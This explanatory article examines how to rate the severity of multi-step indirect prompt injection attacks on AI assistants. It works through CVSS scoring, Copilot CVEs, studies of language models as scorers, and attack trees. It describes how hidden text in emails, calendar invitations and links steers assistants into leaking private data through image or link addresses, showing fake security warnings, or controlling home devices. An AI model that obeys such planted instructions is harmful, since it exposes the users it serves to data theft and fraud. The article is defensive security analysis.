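# Rating how serious multi-step attacks on AI assistants are in practice

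## Attacks that need the user's help, and what a severity rating is for

An AI assistant is a program that uses a large language model, a system trained to continue text, to answer requests in everyday language. Products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot can also read a user's email, calendar and files, search the web, and act through other software. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the assistant will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them as if the user had typed them.

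Many attacks on AI assistants are chained attacks, which succeed only if several steps succeed in turn. Often the victim has to take one of those steps, such as asking for a summary, clicking a link or approving something. This makes it hard for security teams to decide how serious the flaw is, because the attack rarely succeeds against any one person, but an attacker can send the same email to millions of people at almost no extra cost.

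### How planted text steers an assistant

When a user asks for a summary of their inbox, the software around the model fetches the messages and combines them with the user's request and the developer's instructions. The model receives all of this as text, and nothing in it reliably separates the instructions from the messages. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for attacks that exploit this, and compared processing retrieved text to running a stranger's program. In one of the paper's tests, Bing Chat could read the page the user had open in Microsoft's Edge browser, and instructions on that page took effect even when the user couldn't see them.

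Greshake and colleagues list several ways an attacker can get the text in front of the model: public pages that a search will turn up, emails sent to the target, text that a user copies from a website and pastes into the assistant, and short injections that make the model fetch a longer one from elsewhere. Email matters most for a rating because the sender chooses how many people receive it.

Developers can filter out known attacks and train models to ignore suspicious instructions. But Schneier (2025) argues in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants* that nobody can block these attacks as a class, because current models cannot separate trusted commands from untrusted data. If that is right, anyone rating such a flaw has to estimate how often the model follows the malicious instructions, whereas an ordinary software bug is usually either present or fixed.

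### Two kinds of user cooperation

These attacks need the user for two reasons. First, some assistants read mail only on request, so the planted text has no effect until the user asks the assistant to read it. Second, the attacker wants something to happen outside the conversation, and the model may be unable to cause it directly.

Microsoft (2025), for example, describes two ways for stolen data to reach an attacker. In the first, the planted text can make the model put an image in its answer, with the private data in the image's web address. The browser sends the data to the attacker's server when it loads the image, without any action from the user. In the second, the model shows a link with the data in its address, and the data is sent only if the user clicks. The software developer Willison (2025) had seen the link version, or something close to it, in a dozen products.

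An attacker can also get information out by persuading the user to reveal it over the phone. *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) describes an attack that a researcher reported to 0DIN, a programme that rewards people for finding flaws in AI models. The attacker puts invisible text in an email. When the recipient asks Gemini to summarise the email, Gemini adds a false security warning urging the recipient to phone a number. The attacker gets nothing unless the recipient calls and gives something away.

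That attack needs the user's cooperation twice. Asking for a summary is ordinary use, meaning cooperation that is part of using the assistant normally. Phoning the number is a requested action, meaning something the attacker must ask the user to do, such as clicking a link or approving a step. A fair test is whether the user would have done the same thing without the attack. Ordinary use happens constantly, so the attacker only has to wait. A requested action depends on persuading someone who may hesitate, ignore the request or become suspicious.

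Some attacks need only ordinary use of the assistant. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, demonstrated 14 attack scenarios against Gemini assistants, using their own accounts. In one, the instructions were in the title of a calendar invitation. The user sent two messages of a kind people already send, asking Gemini about upcoming meetings and then thanking it for the answer, and the assistant opened the windows of the user's home.

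Other attacks begin with the action they need from the user. *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a flaw that let one click on a crafted link load the attacker's instructions into the victim's session. The assistant could then carry out the rest of the attack. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* describes an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that chained three bugs and also started with a single click.

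Security people often sort attacks into zero-click, which need no action from the victim, and one-click, which need one. These labels work well for requested actions but poorly for ordinary use, because it is unclear whether "summarise my inbox" counts as a click. Version 4.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard 0 to 10 severity score for software flaws, makes a somewhat similar distinction. According to Tenable's *CVSSv4 is coming*, it separates passive interaction, which involves no conscious decision, from active interaction, which the user performs on purpose.

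How much an attack needs the user's cooperation can also change after it is discovered. Google's defences against the calendar attacks included more confirmation prompts before sensitive actions. When such a prompt is added to an attack that previously needed only ordinary use of the assistant, the attacker must also get the user to approve the action.

### Severity, likelihood and risk

Severity is how bad a flaw is if someone exploits it. Likelihood is how probable it is that someone tries the attack and succeeds within a stated time. Risk combines likelihood with the harm done. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines risk similarly, as typically a function of an event's adverse impacts and the likelihood that it occurs.

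The bodies that publish ratings explicitly distinguish severity from risk. Microsoft's *Security Update Severity Rating System* rates each flaw by "the worst theoretical outcome" of its exploitation, and refers readers to a separate index for the likelihood that working attack code will appear within 30 days of a fix. A heading in the *CVSS v3.1 User Guide* from FIRST, which owns CVSS, reads "CVSS Measures Severity, not Risk". *Measuring the severity of vulnerabilities*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, concludes that nobody should use the score as the only tool for assessing risk.

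In practice, severity ratings usually also include how easy the flaw is to exploit, which is partly a matter of likelihood. If an attack needs the victim to click, that affects how often the theft succeeds, but not how much harm a successful theft does. A severity scale that gives such attacks a lower grade is therefore partly rating likelihood, and only coarsely, because it lowers the grade by the same amount whether nearly everyone would click or almost nobody would.

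This would be a quibble about words if nothing hung on the rating, but several decisions do.

- **Fixing order.** Vendors receive more reports than they can deal with at once. For its online services, Microsoft uses severity to sort incoming reports and states that it always prioritises Important and Critical issues, the top two of its four grades.
- **Bounty payments.** Many companies pay outsiders who report flaws, and they commonly pay more for a higher rating. A researcher whose attack needs one click then has money riding on how the company counts that click.
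- **Public advisories.** Published ratings tell customers how fast to act. Microsoft recommends installing Critical updates immediately and Important ones at the earliest opportunity. For Moderate ones it suggests only that customers consider the update.

When an assistant runs on the vendor's own servers, customers often don't need to install a fix. The severity rating then mainly helps the vendor decide whether fixing the flaw can wait.

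### The dispute over clicks

Microsoft's severity classification for AI systems gives a lower rating to attacks that need the user's help. A prompt injection that lets an attacker steal another user's data is Critical if it needs no user interaction, but Important if it needs "one or more clicks". Figueroa rates the false-warning attack as a Moderate risk for a similar reason, since it can reach many people through bulk spam but still needs the user's help.

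There is a good case for rating an attack as less serious when it needs the user's help. Each action it needs is another place where it can fail, and another chance for a filter, a warning or the user's suspicion to stop it. If two flaws are otherwise equal, the one that needs a click will harm fewer people, so it is sensible for a team with a queue of reports to put the zero-click flaw first.

Lowering a severity rating because an attack needs the user's help becomes a problem when that help is just ordinary use. Microsoft avoids this in its general scale for software, where a flaw is Critical if an attacker's code can run without warning during unavoidable common use, such as browsing to a web page or opening an email. Asking an assistant to summarise the inbox seems to be today's equivalent of opening an email. The classification for AI systems gives clicks as its example of interaction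 and leaves open whether such a request also counts.

Nassi and colleagues, by contrast, argue that industry underrates these attacks. They concede that their own could be classed as one-click, since the victim has to ask about meetings or email. But they argue that the average user checks those several times a day, which makes the attack effectively zero-click, and they settle on the label "1/2-click". They add that an attacker can scale up with negligible effort by sending the invitation to more people. Greshake and colleagues had already written in 2023 of attacks "potentially affecting millions" of users.

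The assistants have since grown well past that. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. A month later, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reported that Alphabet's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. An attack that reached everyone in OpenAI's count and worked on one person in a million would still have 1,200 victims. No real attack has that reach. The totals are an upper limit on the number of people exposed, because many users have never connected a mailbox to their assistant.

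The evidence from the calendar attacks is also limited. Nassi and colleagues rated 73% of the threats they analysed as High to Critical risk, but their likelihood scores are averages of six judgements rather than counts of victims. Each judgement is scored from 0 to 3: the equipment, expertise, knowledge and preparation that the attack takes, how often the opportunity arises, and how much the user must do. Most of these describe how easy the attack is to launch. Averaging also gives the user's part little weight. By the scores they describe, a typical attack in the paper averages 2.5, or "very likely". A phishing version, in which the victim must hand over personal details, loses two points on user interaction but still averages about 2.2, which they class as "likely". If nine in ten people refused to give their details, the number of victims would fall by a factor of ten, but the score would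 stay the same.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Requiring a click from the user is a sound reason to rank one flaw below another, but it is very little help in predicting how many people the lower-ranked flaw will hurt. A rater needs at least rough numbers to predict that.

### An example with numbers

The running example is an invented email attack. An attacker sends one message with hidden instructions to 1 million accounts. If a user asks the assistant to summarise their inbox and the model follows the hidden instructions, the summary includes a link whose address contains some of the user's private text. Clicking the link sends that text to the attacker.

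| Step | Probability, given the step before | Accounts remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker emails the accounts | (start) | 1,000,000 |
| The mail system delivers the message | 0.5 | 500,000 |
| The user asks the assistant to summarise the inbox | 0.2 | 100,000 |
| The model obeys the hidden text and shows the link | 0.05 | 5,000 |
| The user clicks, and private text leaves | 0.1 | 500 |

The probability that the attack succeeds against one account is the product of the four figures:

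0.5 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0005

That is one account in 2,000, or an average of 500 victims from 1 million emails. All four figures are assumed rather than measured, and any of them could be several times too high or too low for a real product.

The multiplication is valid only because each figure is conditional on the step before. The 0.1 is the share of people who click among those whose assistant has just shown them the link. The share who click on links in general could be quite different, since a user may trust an assistant's summary more than a stranger's email. The 0.2 depends on how long the rater is willing to wait, because more users will have asked for a summary after a week than after an hour, as long as the message is still recent enough for the assistant to include it.

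The product is also conditional on somebody sending the emails. A full estimate of likelihood would multiply it by the chance that an attacker does so within the stated time.

In this example, the summary request is ordinary use and the click is a requested action. If the data could leave through an image that loads by itself, no click would be needed and the attack would have 5,000 victims. Requiring the click cuts that to 500, which supports Microsoft's lower grade for attacks that need one, but a stranger would still have the private text of those 500 people. The attacker could also get back to 5,000 victims by emailing 10 million accounts at the same rates, though a campaign that large might well trigger mail filters and lower the delivery rate.

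## Scoring the attack with CVSS, and what the score leaves out

Scoring the running example with CVSS takes a few minutes. Version 3.1 dates from 2019, and Microsoft was still using it for flaws in its Copilot assistants in 2026. The scorer picks one value for each of eight metrics, and a fixed formula turns those values into a base score from 0 to 10. FIRST intends the base score to describe the flaw itself, assuming the "reasonable worst case impact" across the places where the software runs.

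### The base formula

Four of the metrics describe how easy the flaw is to exploit. Each value has a numerical weight, and a higher weight means an easier attack.

| Metric | What the scorer decides | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | How far away the attacker can be | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.2 |
| Attack Complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
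| Privileges Required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27 |
| User Interaction (UI) | Whether anyone besides the attacker must take part | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Three more metrics describe the damage: how much the attacker can read (confidentiality, C), alter (integrity, I) or put out of service (availability, A). Each is High (0.56), Low (0.22) or None (0). An impact sub-score (ISS) combines them:

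ISS = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

The eighth metric, Scope (S), records whether the damage spreads from the flawed component into something with separate access controls. If it does not, scope is Unchanged, and:

Impact = 6.42 × ISS

Base score = Impact + Exploitability

If scope is Changed, the Low and High weights for Privileges Required rise to 0.68 and 0.5, and:

Impact = 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)¹⁵

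Base score = 1.08 × (Impact + Exploitability)

The maximum score is 10, and scores are always rounded up to one decimal place. A flaw with no impact scores 0. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High, and 9.0 or more Critical.

The CVSS formula adds impact to exploitability, whereas an estimate of expected harm would multiply harm by probability. A flaw that exposes all of a system's data therefore gets 3.6 points for impact no matter how hard it is to exploit.

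### Scoring the running example

In the running example, the attacker can send the email from anywhere (AV:N, in the usual shorthand) and needs no account on the victim's system (PR:N). The user has to act (UI:R). Suppose the stolen text is a serious loss of confidentiality (C:H), and the attacker alters nothing and interrupts no service. With Attack Complexity Low and Scope Unchanged:

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.835

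Impact = 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595

Base score = 6.430, which rounds up to 6.5

If the attack needed nothing from the user, exploitability would rise to 3.887 and the score to 7.5, which would move the flaw's rating from Medium to High.

Most of the example's four probabilities don't affect this score. The mail system stops half the messages, but FIRST tells scorers to assume that the attacker already knows about default defences, and to record target-specific filters separately. The summary request and the click both fall under User Interaction, so two actions count the same as one. The remaining probability, the 5% chance that the model obeys, could affect Attack Complexity.

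Attack Complexity is Low if the attacker "can expect repeatable success", and High if success depends on conditions the attacker doesn't control. The planted text fails 19 times in 20 against any one mailbox, even after the user has asked for a summary, which suggests High. But an attacker who emails a million accounts can expect about 5,000 people to see the link, which looks repeatable. Both readings seem defensible. Choosing High lowers the score to 5.3.

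Scope is just as open to argument. According to FIRST's *User Guide* (2019), a web application flaw that affects users' browsers changes scope, but one that exposes the application's database usually doesn't if the application and database share credentials. An assistant that reads the mailbox with the user's own credentials resembles the database case. A changed scope, which raises the score to 7.4, is easier to defend if the assistant and the mailbox come from different companies, or if the scorer focuses on the browser that sends the text out.

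| Attack Complexity | Scope | Score if the user must act | Score if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Unchanged | 5.3 | 5.9 |
| High | Changed | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| Low | Unchanged | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| Low | Changed | 7.4 | 8.6 |

With the click still required, the score can range from 5.3 to 7.4, a spread about twice as large as the difference the click makes. Rating confidentiality also takes judgement. FIRST allows High for partial access if the information is serious enough, and Low if the loss is limited or the attacker can't control what leaks. Choosing Low and keeping the other metrics from the original calculation gives a score of 4.3.

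### One point for any amount of cooperation

Requiring user interaction lowers the attack's score by about one point (0.6 to 1.2, depending on the row of the table). That deduction is fixed, and changing the running example's assumptions one at a time shows how little the resulting score reflects the number of victims.

| Version of the attack | Victims | Base score |
|---|---|---|
| Running example: 10% of those shown the link click | 500 | 6.5 |
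| 1% click | 50 | 6.5 |
| 60% click | 3,000 | 6.5 |
| Three clicks in turn, each with a 10% chance | 5 | 6.5 |
| The attacker emails 10 million accounts | 5,000 | 6.5 |
| An image sends the data, with no click | 5,000 | 6.5 or 7.5 |

The image version has two possible scores, depending on whether the user's request for a summary counts as user interaction. FIRST's definition of Required covers any case where a user must "take some action" first, which, read literally, includes the request. The score then stays the same even though removing the click multiplies the number of victims by ten. A scorer who regards the request as normal use of the product would choose None and get 7.5.

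The score doesn't depend on the number of users. FIRST lists the number of customers on a product line, along with monetary losses, among the factors "outside the scope of CVSS". The score also doesn't cover everything an attacker might later do with leaked information. FIRST's guide gives the example of a web server that discloses its administrator's password. The scorer should count only the loss of confidentiality, because nobody knows whether the attacker can reach a place to log in. Similarly, if the text stolen in the running example contained a password-reset code, the scorer couldn't simply add the takeover of that account to the score.

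CVSS has two optional groups of metrics for adjusting a base score. One metric in the temporal group rates the state of attack code, and FIRST describes it as measuring the likelihood of attack. Its weights range only from 0.91, when no attack code exists, to 1, when attackers have reliable automated tools. In the running example, this changes the score from 6.5 to 6.0 at most.

The environmental group lets an organisation adjust the score to its own circumstances. A law firm that gave confidentiality the highest importance rating would raise the running example's score from 6.5 to 8.3. The adjusted score reflects how much the firm's secrets matter to it, but again not how many of its staff would click.

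### What version 4.0 changes

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0* lists the changes in the 2023 release, three of which matter for attacks that need the user's help.

User Interaction now has three values: None, Passive and Active. Debricked's *The CVSS score gets updated to CVSS v4.0* explains that an action is passive if the user can't reasonably recognise it as part of an attack, and active if an educated user could. Asking for a summary is passive, so the image version of the running example would be Passive. The link version is probably Active, because the user decides to click, and Tenable's description depends on whether the user makes a conscious decision. By Debricked's test, though, the click could be passive, because the link appears in a summary from the user's own assistant and may give even a careful person no reason for suspicion.

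The second change is a new metric, Attack Requirements, which is either None or Present. As Debricked describes it, the metric covers conditions that weren't intended as defences but still make the attack harder, for example by forcing the attacker to try several times. A model that obeys planted instructions only one time in 20 seems to fit, but its resistance may be partly due to its developer training it to ignore them. Such training is a defence, which comes under Attack Complexity. The scorer would need to know why the model refuses, and even its developer may find that hard to say.

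FIRST also removed Scope. The scorer now rates the damage to the vulnerable system and to any subsequent systems separately, with High, Low or None for confidentiality, integrity and availability in each. For an email assistant, this is clearer than Scope, a single setting that changed the whole formula, though the scorer still has to decide whether the mailbox is part of the vulnerable system or a subsequent system.

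The exploitability and impact metrics that Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* lists for version 4.0 don't count users or measure a rate of cooperation. A supplemental metric, Automatable, records whether an attacker can automate the attack across many targets, which is the main worry with planted emails. But FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, the specification for version 4.0, states that supplemental metrics "do not modify the final score".

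### Scoring a chain of flaws

FIRST designed CVSS to rate individual flaws, but the version 3.1 guide also explains how to score a chain of flaws used in one attack. The scorer should publish each flaw's score along with a score for the chain. The chain's score combines the exploitability metrics of the flaw that is easiest to exploit with the impact metrics of the flaw that does the most damage.

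The guide's example chains two software flaws. Flaw A scores 7.8 and gives full control of a machine, but only to someone who already has an ordinary account on it. Flaw B scores 6.3 and lets a stranger on the internet run code with limited effects if a local user cooperates. An attacker can use B to get onto the machine and then A to take it over. The chain scores 8.8 because it combines B's exploitability with A's impact.

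The chain's score of 8.8, compared with 7.8 and 6.3 for the individual flaws, is reasonable as a measure of severity because together the flaws let a stranger do something that neither allows alone. But the higher score doesn't mean the attack is more likely to succeed. The chain works only if both parts work, so it can't succeed more often than the less reliable one.

The method helps with an attack such as the one on Microsoft 365 Copilot that chained three bugs. The scorer would publish a score for each bug and a fourth for the whole attack. The method helps much less with the running example. A scorer could treat the example as two flaws, since the model obeys text in an email and the assistant displays links that carry private data to a stranger's server. Combining them gives 6.5 again. The summary request and the click aren't flaws, so the chaining rule doesn't cover them. Recording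 a probability for each step requires a different tool, such as an attack tree, a diagram that splits the attacker's goal into steps and alternatives.

### Two Copilot flaws from March 2026

In March 2026, Microsoft disclosed two flaws that could have let an attacker get private information through Copilot. Each has a CVE, a public identifier for a known software flaw.

| | CVE-2026-26136 | CVE-2026-26133 |
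|---|---|---|
| Product | Microsoft Copilot | M365 Copilot |
| User interaction, according to Microsoft | Required | Required |
| Confidentiality impact | High | High |
| Integrity impact | None | Low |
| Base score from Microsoft's metrics | 6.5 (Medium) | 7.1 (High) |
| Microsoft's own severity label | Critical | Important |

Microsoft (2026) scored CVE-2026-26136 at 6.5, using the same metric values as the running example. Two weeks later, on 1 April, a second scorer set user interaction to None, which gives 7.5. The change history in *Microsoft Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), a page on the tracking site cvefeed.io, shows this analysis, which evidently came from the National Vulnerability Database, run by NIST. A customer who looks up this flaw may therefore find it rated Medium or High, depending on whether the scorer thought a user had to do anything.

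Microsoft gave the more severe label to the flaw with the lower CVSS score. STAR Labs' *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* lists CVE-2026-26133 at 7.1 and "Important", while Microsoft's advisory labels CVE-2026-26136 "Critical", although it scores 6.5. The scores differ only because CVE-2026-26133 also involves a small loss of integrity. CVELogic's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) gives that flaw an exploitability of 2.8 and an impact of 4.2. Without the integrity loss, its impact would be 3.6 and its score would also be 6.5.

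The labels come from Microsoft's separate severity scale, so they needn't follow CVSS. CVE-2026-26136 may have needed only ordinary use of Copilot, which CVSS would count as user interaction. Microsoft's classification for AI systems lowers the grade for attacks that need clicks, but it might not count ordinary use as interaction. This explanation is a guess, because the public description of the flaw is a single sentence that leaves out what the user had to do.

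A third flaw, CVE-2026-26164, allows a cleaner comparison with CVE-2026-26136 because Microsoft scored both. Lutra Security's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) reproduces Microsoft's metrics for CVE-2026-26164, published in May. They match those for CVE-2026-26136 except that user interaction is None. The score is 7.5, exactly one point higher, which is the difference the formula produces when only that metric changes.

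Microsoft fixed CVE-2026-26136 on its own servers and told customers they needed to do nothing. The choice between a score of 6.5 and 7.5 therefore did not affect how fast customers installed a fix. CVE-2026-26133, however, affected 20 products, including Outlook and Word on phones, and those needed updates.

### Where the weights come from, and how far scorers agree

The 0.62 for required interaction comes from fitting the CVSS formula to a set of severity levels, and is not an estimate of the proportion of users who cooperate. According to FIRST's specification, the group that maintains CVSS assigned metric values to real flaws and sorted them into severity levels. It then worked with the consultancy Deloitte & Touche to adjust the formula until the scores fitted those levels. The group accepted errors of up to half a point, so a combination of metric values its members expected to be High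 could score anything from 6.6 to 9.3.

The weights therefore summarise a group of experts' opinions about severity. That may be a good basis for sorting flaws, but the numbers mean less than their decimal places suggest. None, Low and High are ranks, which give an order but not the distances between steps. The formula turns them into 0, 0.22 and 0.56 and does arithmetic on them, but FIRST's account includes no measurement of harm to support those distances. A score of 7.5 is worse than 6.5 in the experts' ordering, but nobody can say whether it is a little worse or ten times worse. Adding the scores of several flaws, or dividing a score by the cost of a fix, also has no clear meaning.

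Very different flaws can also get the same score. A post on the blog dotat.at counts 2,592 combinations of metric values, which map unevenly onto 101 possible scores. The server that reveals its administrator's password scores 7.5 in FIRST's guide. The running example also scores 7.5 if it requires no user interaction, although the password could give an attacker access to a whole company's server and the email attack exposes some of one person's text.

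The argument over CVE-2026-26136 isn't unusual. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for CERT/CC as of 02/09/2023* (2023) compares NIST's metric values with those from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of flaws. The two agreed on 228 of 272 values, or 84%. Each assessment has eight metrics, so they disagreed on more than one per assessment on average. For CVE-2017-3211, they differed on attack complexity, privileges and confidentiality. NIST explains that this assessment predates its programme for aligning scores, so newer ones may agree better. Both organisations are experienced, and they were scoring conventional software, where the metrics should be easiest to apply.

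### Severity, not risk

FIRST's warning that CVSS doesn't measure risk is a good answer to much of this criticism. FIRST clarified the warning in version 3.1, partly because people were using the score where they needed a fuller assessment, and it recommends adding factors such as exposure and threat. Its *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) keeps the warning. On this view, 6.5 fairly describes how severe the flaw in the running example is, but the security team still has to estimate the number of victims separately.

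That answer is right about what CVSS is for, but a team that follows it can count the user's click twice. The base score of 6.5 is already lower because the attack requires user interaction, and multiplying it by the probability that users click lowers it again for the same reason. A team that estimates likelihood separately should start from the harm to each victim and leave out the exploitability part of the score.

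Organisations also make decisions based on the score alone. FIRST's 2019 guide notes that businesses handling card payments must show that none of their systems has a flaw scoring 4.0 or more. The running example would fail that test whether it scored 4.3, 6.5 or 7.4. The arguments over scope and complexity make no difference under a rule like this, and neither does the number of people who would click.

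### Studies of CVSS on language-model flaws

Researchers have started to test whether CVSS works for attacks on language models, but these studies often use language models as the scorers. That makes it hard to separate the weaknesses of CVSS from those of the scorer.

*On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, 2024) is an early attempt to score attacks on language models with CVSS. The researchers collected 56 attacks, eight from each of seven types, ranging from prompt injection to copying a model or poisoning its training data. Three AI systems, including GPT-4o, rated every attack with CVSS and three other schemes. The researchers then averaged the three ratings for each factor and reviewed the reasoning behind them. The scores varied little across the attacks, and the researchers concluded that many of the factors,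 especially those with fixed values as in CVSS, are a poor fit for attacks on language models.

As a check on the method, the AI systems also scored nine older software flaws that already had official ratings, and their CVSS values matched the official ones exactly for seven. This supports the method less than it seems to, because the official scores had been public for years and the models may have seen them in training. Averaging three ratings also reduces some of the differences between attacks. Even so, attacks as different as stealing a model and planting text in an email should have more widely spread scores on a scale that suits them.

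The same attack does different damage in different products, which is part of the difficulty. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review of 198 papers on attacks and defences, gives each threat a severity level and records which kinds of system it applies to, such as a chatbot or an agent that can act through other software. With CVSS, a rater would have to express the same thing by scoring each product separately. FIRST's guide allows one flaw to have several base scores if it affects several products.

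Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *SkillVetBench*, applied CVSS 4.0 to skills, which are add-ons that give an AI agent new abilities, often through written instructions. A language model read each skill and chose the metric values, and ordinary software calculated the score. Skills in the "data exposure" category averaged 1.84 and those in the "supply chain" category 2.30, both well inside the Low band, although the same system judged them suspicious. The researchers attribute the low scores to CVSS having no metric for how easily someone can hijack an agent through its instructions, or for how much worse a skill becomes when combined with others.

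That criticism is fair, but it may not explain averages this low. Under version 3.1, even a remote attack that needs the user's help and leaks only a little data scores 4.3. An average below 2 suggests that the model often recorded no damage, perhaps because it only read the skills and never ran them. CVSS is also designed to rate flaws, and a malicious add-on isn't a flaw in the usual sense because it does what its maker intended.

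Feng, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Narratives Mislead*, found errors in the other direction, with language models often scoring flaws too high. They had eight models score 240 reports from Huntr, a platform that pays for reports of flaws. The vendor and the researcher had agreed on a full set of CVSS metrics for each report. With the best instructions, the models picked the right severity level 49.58% of the time, against 39.17% for always answering "Medium". Extra training on similar reports raised one small model to 56.25%, which Feng, Li and Zhang treat as an optimistic upper limit. The models scored at least 45% of the reports too high under every version of the instructions. When the instructions included a worked example, no model recognised more than one of the 25 Low flaws.

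Feng and colleagues trace the errors to three misreadings of the specification. When a report said a flaw *could* cause some damage, the models treated that damage as known. They mistook serious damage for a change of scope, which means crossing from one set of access controls to another. Where a report left something out, they assumed the worst.

The eight models are old, and the agreed scores are an imperfect standard because a reporter can often earn more by arguing for a higher score. But a frontier model also made the first mistake. It read a report that someone could change an account's email address without a password, inferred a full account takeover that the report never claimed, and scored it 6.1. When the researchers restructured the report to separate the reporter's claims from their observations, the same model scored it 4.2.

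These mistakes are easy to make with reports about AI assistants, because so much of the harm depends on what is in the mailbox. If a report of the running example mentioned that the stolen text could include a password reset code, an automated scorer might add a High integrity impact and produce 8.1 instead of 6.5. If the report didn't make clear that the user has to click, the scorer might rate the attack as needing no user interaction, which would give 7.5.

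## Breaking the attack into steps with an attack tree

In CVSS, an attack that needs three clicks can get the same score as one that needs a single click. An attack tree shows each step separately, so a rater can assign a number to each and work out how likely the whole attack is to succeed.

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) popularised the method with the example of a safe. The attacker's goal, opening the safe, goes at the top. Below it are four ways to do that: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so that it opens easily later. The goal is an OR node because any one of these is enough. Lower down, overhearing the combination is an AND node because the attacker must both eavesdrop on the owner and get the owner to say it. The analyst keeps splitting steps until they are small enough to estimate, gives each of these end points (the leaves) a value,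 and calculates upward to the goal.

The values can be costs, probabilities or simply "possible" and "impossible". In Schneier's example, the cheapest attack without special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the owner raises that person's pay so that a bribe costs $80,000, the cheapest such attack is to use threats, for $60,000. A rater who looked only at the bribe would overestimate how much protection the pay rise adds.

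Mauw and Oostdijk (2005) gave attack trees a precise meaning in *Foundations of Attack Trees*. A tree stands for a set of attacks, and each attack is a collection of leaves. Two trees that look different are equivalent if they stand for the same set. This matters for ratings because two analysts will rarely draw the same tree but should still reach the same rating.

Their definition ignores the order of the steps. Order matters in a chained attack because nobody can click a link before the assistant shows it. *Attack Trees with Sequential Conjunction* (Jhawar, Kordy and colleagues, 2015) gave the first formal definition of SAND, a node whose steps must happen in sequence. In the paper's example, an attacker can take over a server by either of two routes. One has three steps in sequence, which take 3, 5 and 7 units of time, for a total of 15. The other has two steps that run in parallel and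 take 8 and 9 units, so the fastest attack takes 9. With only AND nodes, an analyst would have to combine the step times the same way for both routes and would get one of them wrong.

### The running example as a tree

The running example needs only one SAND node:

```
GOAL: private text from the mailbox reaches the attacker
└─ SAND
   ├─ the mail system delivers the message          0.5
   ├─ the user asks for a summary of the inbox      0.2
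   ├─ the model obeys and shows the link            0.05
   └─ the user clicks the link                      0.1
```

In most attack trees, the leaves are actions the attacker takes. Here the attacker's work ends once the email is sent, and the leaves are actions by the mail system, the user and the model. The arithmetic is the same, but if a step is failing, the attacker can only rewrite the email or send more of them.

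How finely to split the attack is a matter of judgement. A step probably deserves its own leaf if someone can measure or block it separately. "The model obeys and shows the link" could become two leaves if the developer were considering removing outside links from the assistant's answers. The split doesn't change the result as long as the two new probabilities multiply to 0.05.

### A ready list of stages

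A rater working without a checklist can easily miss a step. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) provides one with seven stages. "Promptware" is the paper's term for planted text that works like malicious software, and a kill chain is a list of the stages an attack goes through.

| Stage | What happens | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The planted text gets into the material the model is reading | Delivery and the summary request |
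| Privilege escalation | The text gets the model to do what its training or instructions forbid | The model obeys |
| Reconnaissance | The text makes the model look for useful files and tools | None |
| Persistence | The text survives into later sessions | The email stays in the mailbox |
| Command and control | The attacker sends the assistant new instructions | None |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other users or programs | None |
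| Actions on objective | The attacker gets the result they wanted | The click sends the text |

Brodt and colleagues accept that attackers may skip or merge stages rather than follow a fixed sequence. They applied the list of stages to 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. The attacks from 2023 used two or three stages, while some later ones used five. They report at least 21 attacks with four or more stages in their abstract but fifteen in their introduction. Their table of individual cases supports the higher figure.

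The number of stages in an attack is a poor guide to how likely it is to succeed. An extra stage can be another point of failure, but persistence gives the attack more chances to succeed. In the running example, the email is still in the inbox when the assistant writes a later summary. Lateral movement has a larger effect, because an assistant that forwards the planted text to its user's contacts adds new targets to the original million.

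The list also has no stage for the user's cooperation. The user's summary request falls under initial access, and the click falls under actions on objective. A rater can use the seven stages to check the attacker's steps in the tree, but has to add the user's steps separately.

### Calculating upward

The rule for combining values depends on what the rater wants to know.

| Quantity | All steps needed (AND, SAND) | Alternatives (OR) |
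|---|---|---|
| Chance that the likeliest single route works | Multiply | Take the maximum |
| Chance that at least one route works | Multiply | 1 − ∏(1 − p) |
| Cost of the cheapest attack | Add | Take the minimum |

Multiplying works only with conditional probabilities, like those in the running example. The expression 1 − ∏(1 − p) is 1 minus the product of the routes' chances of failing.

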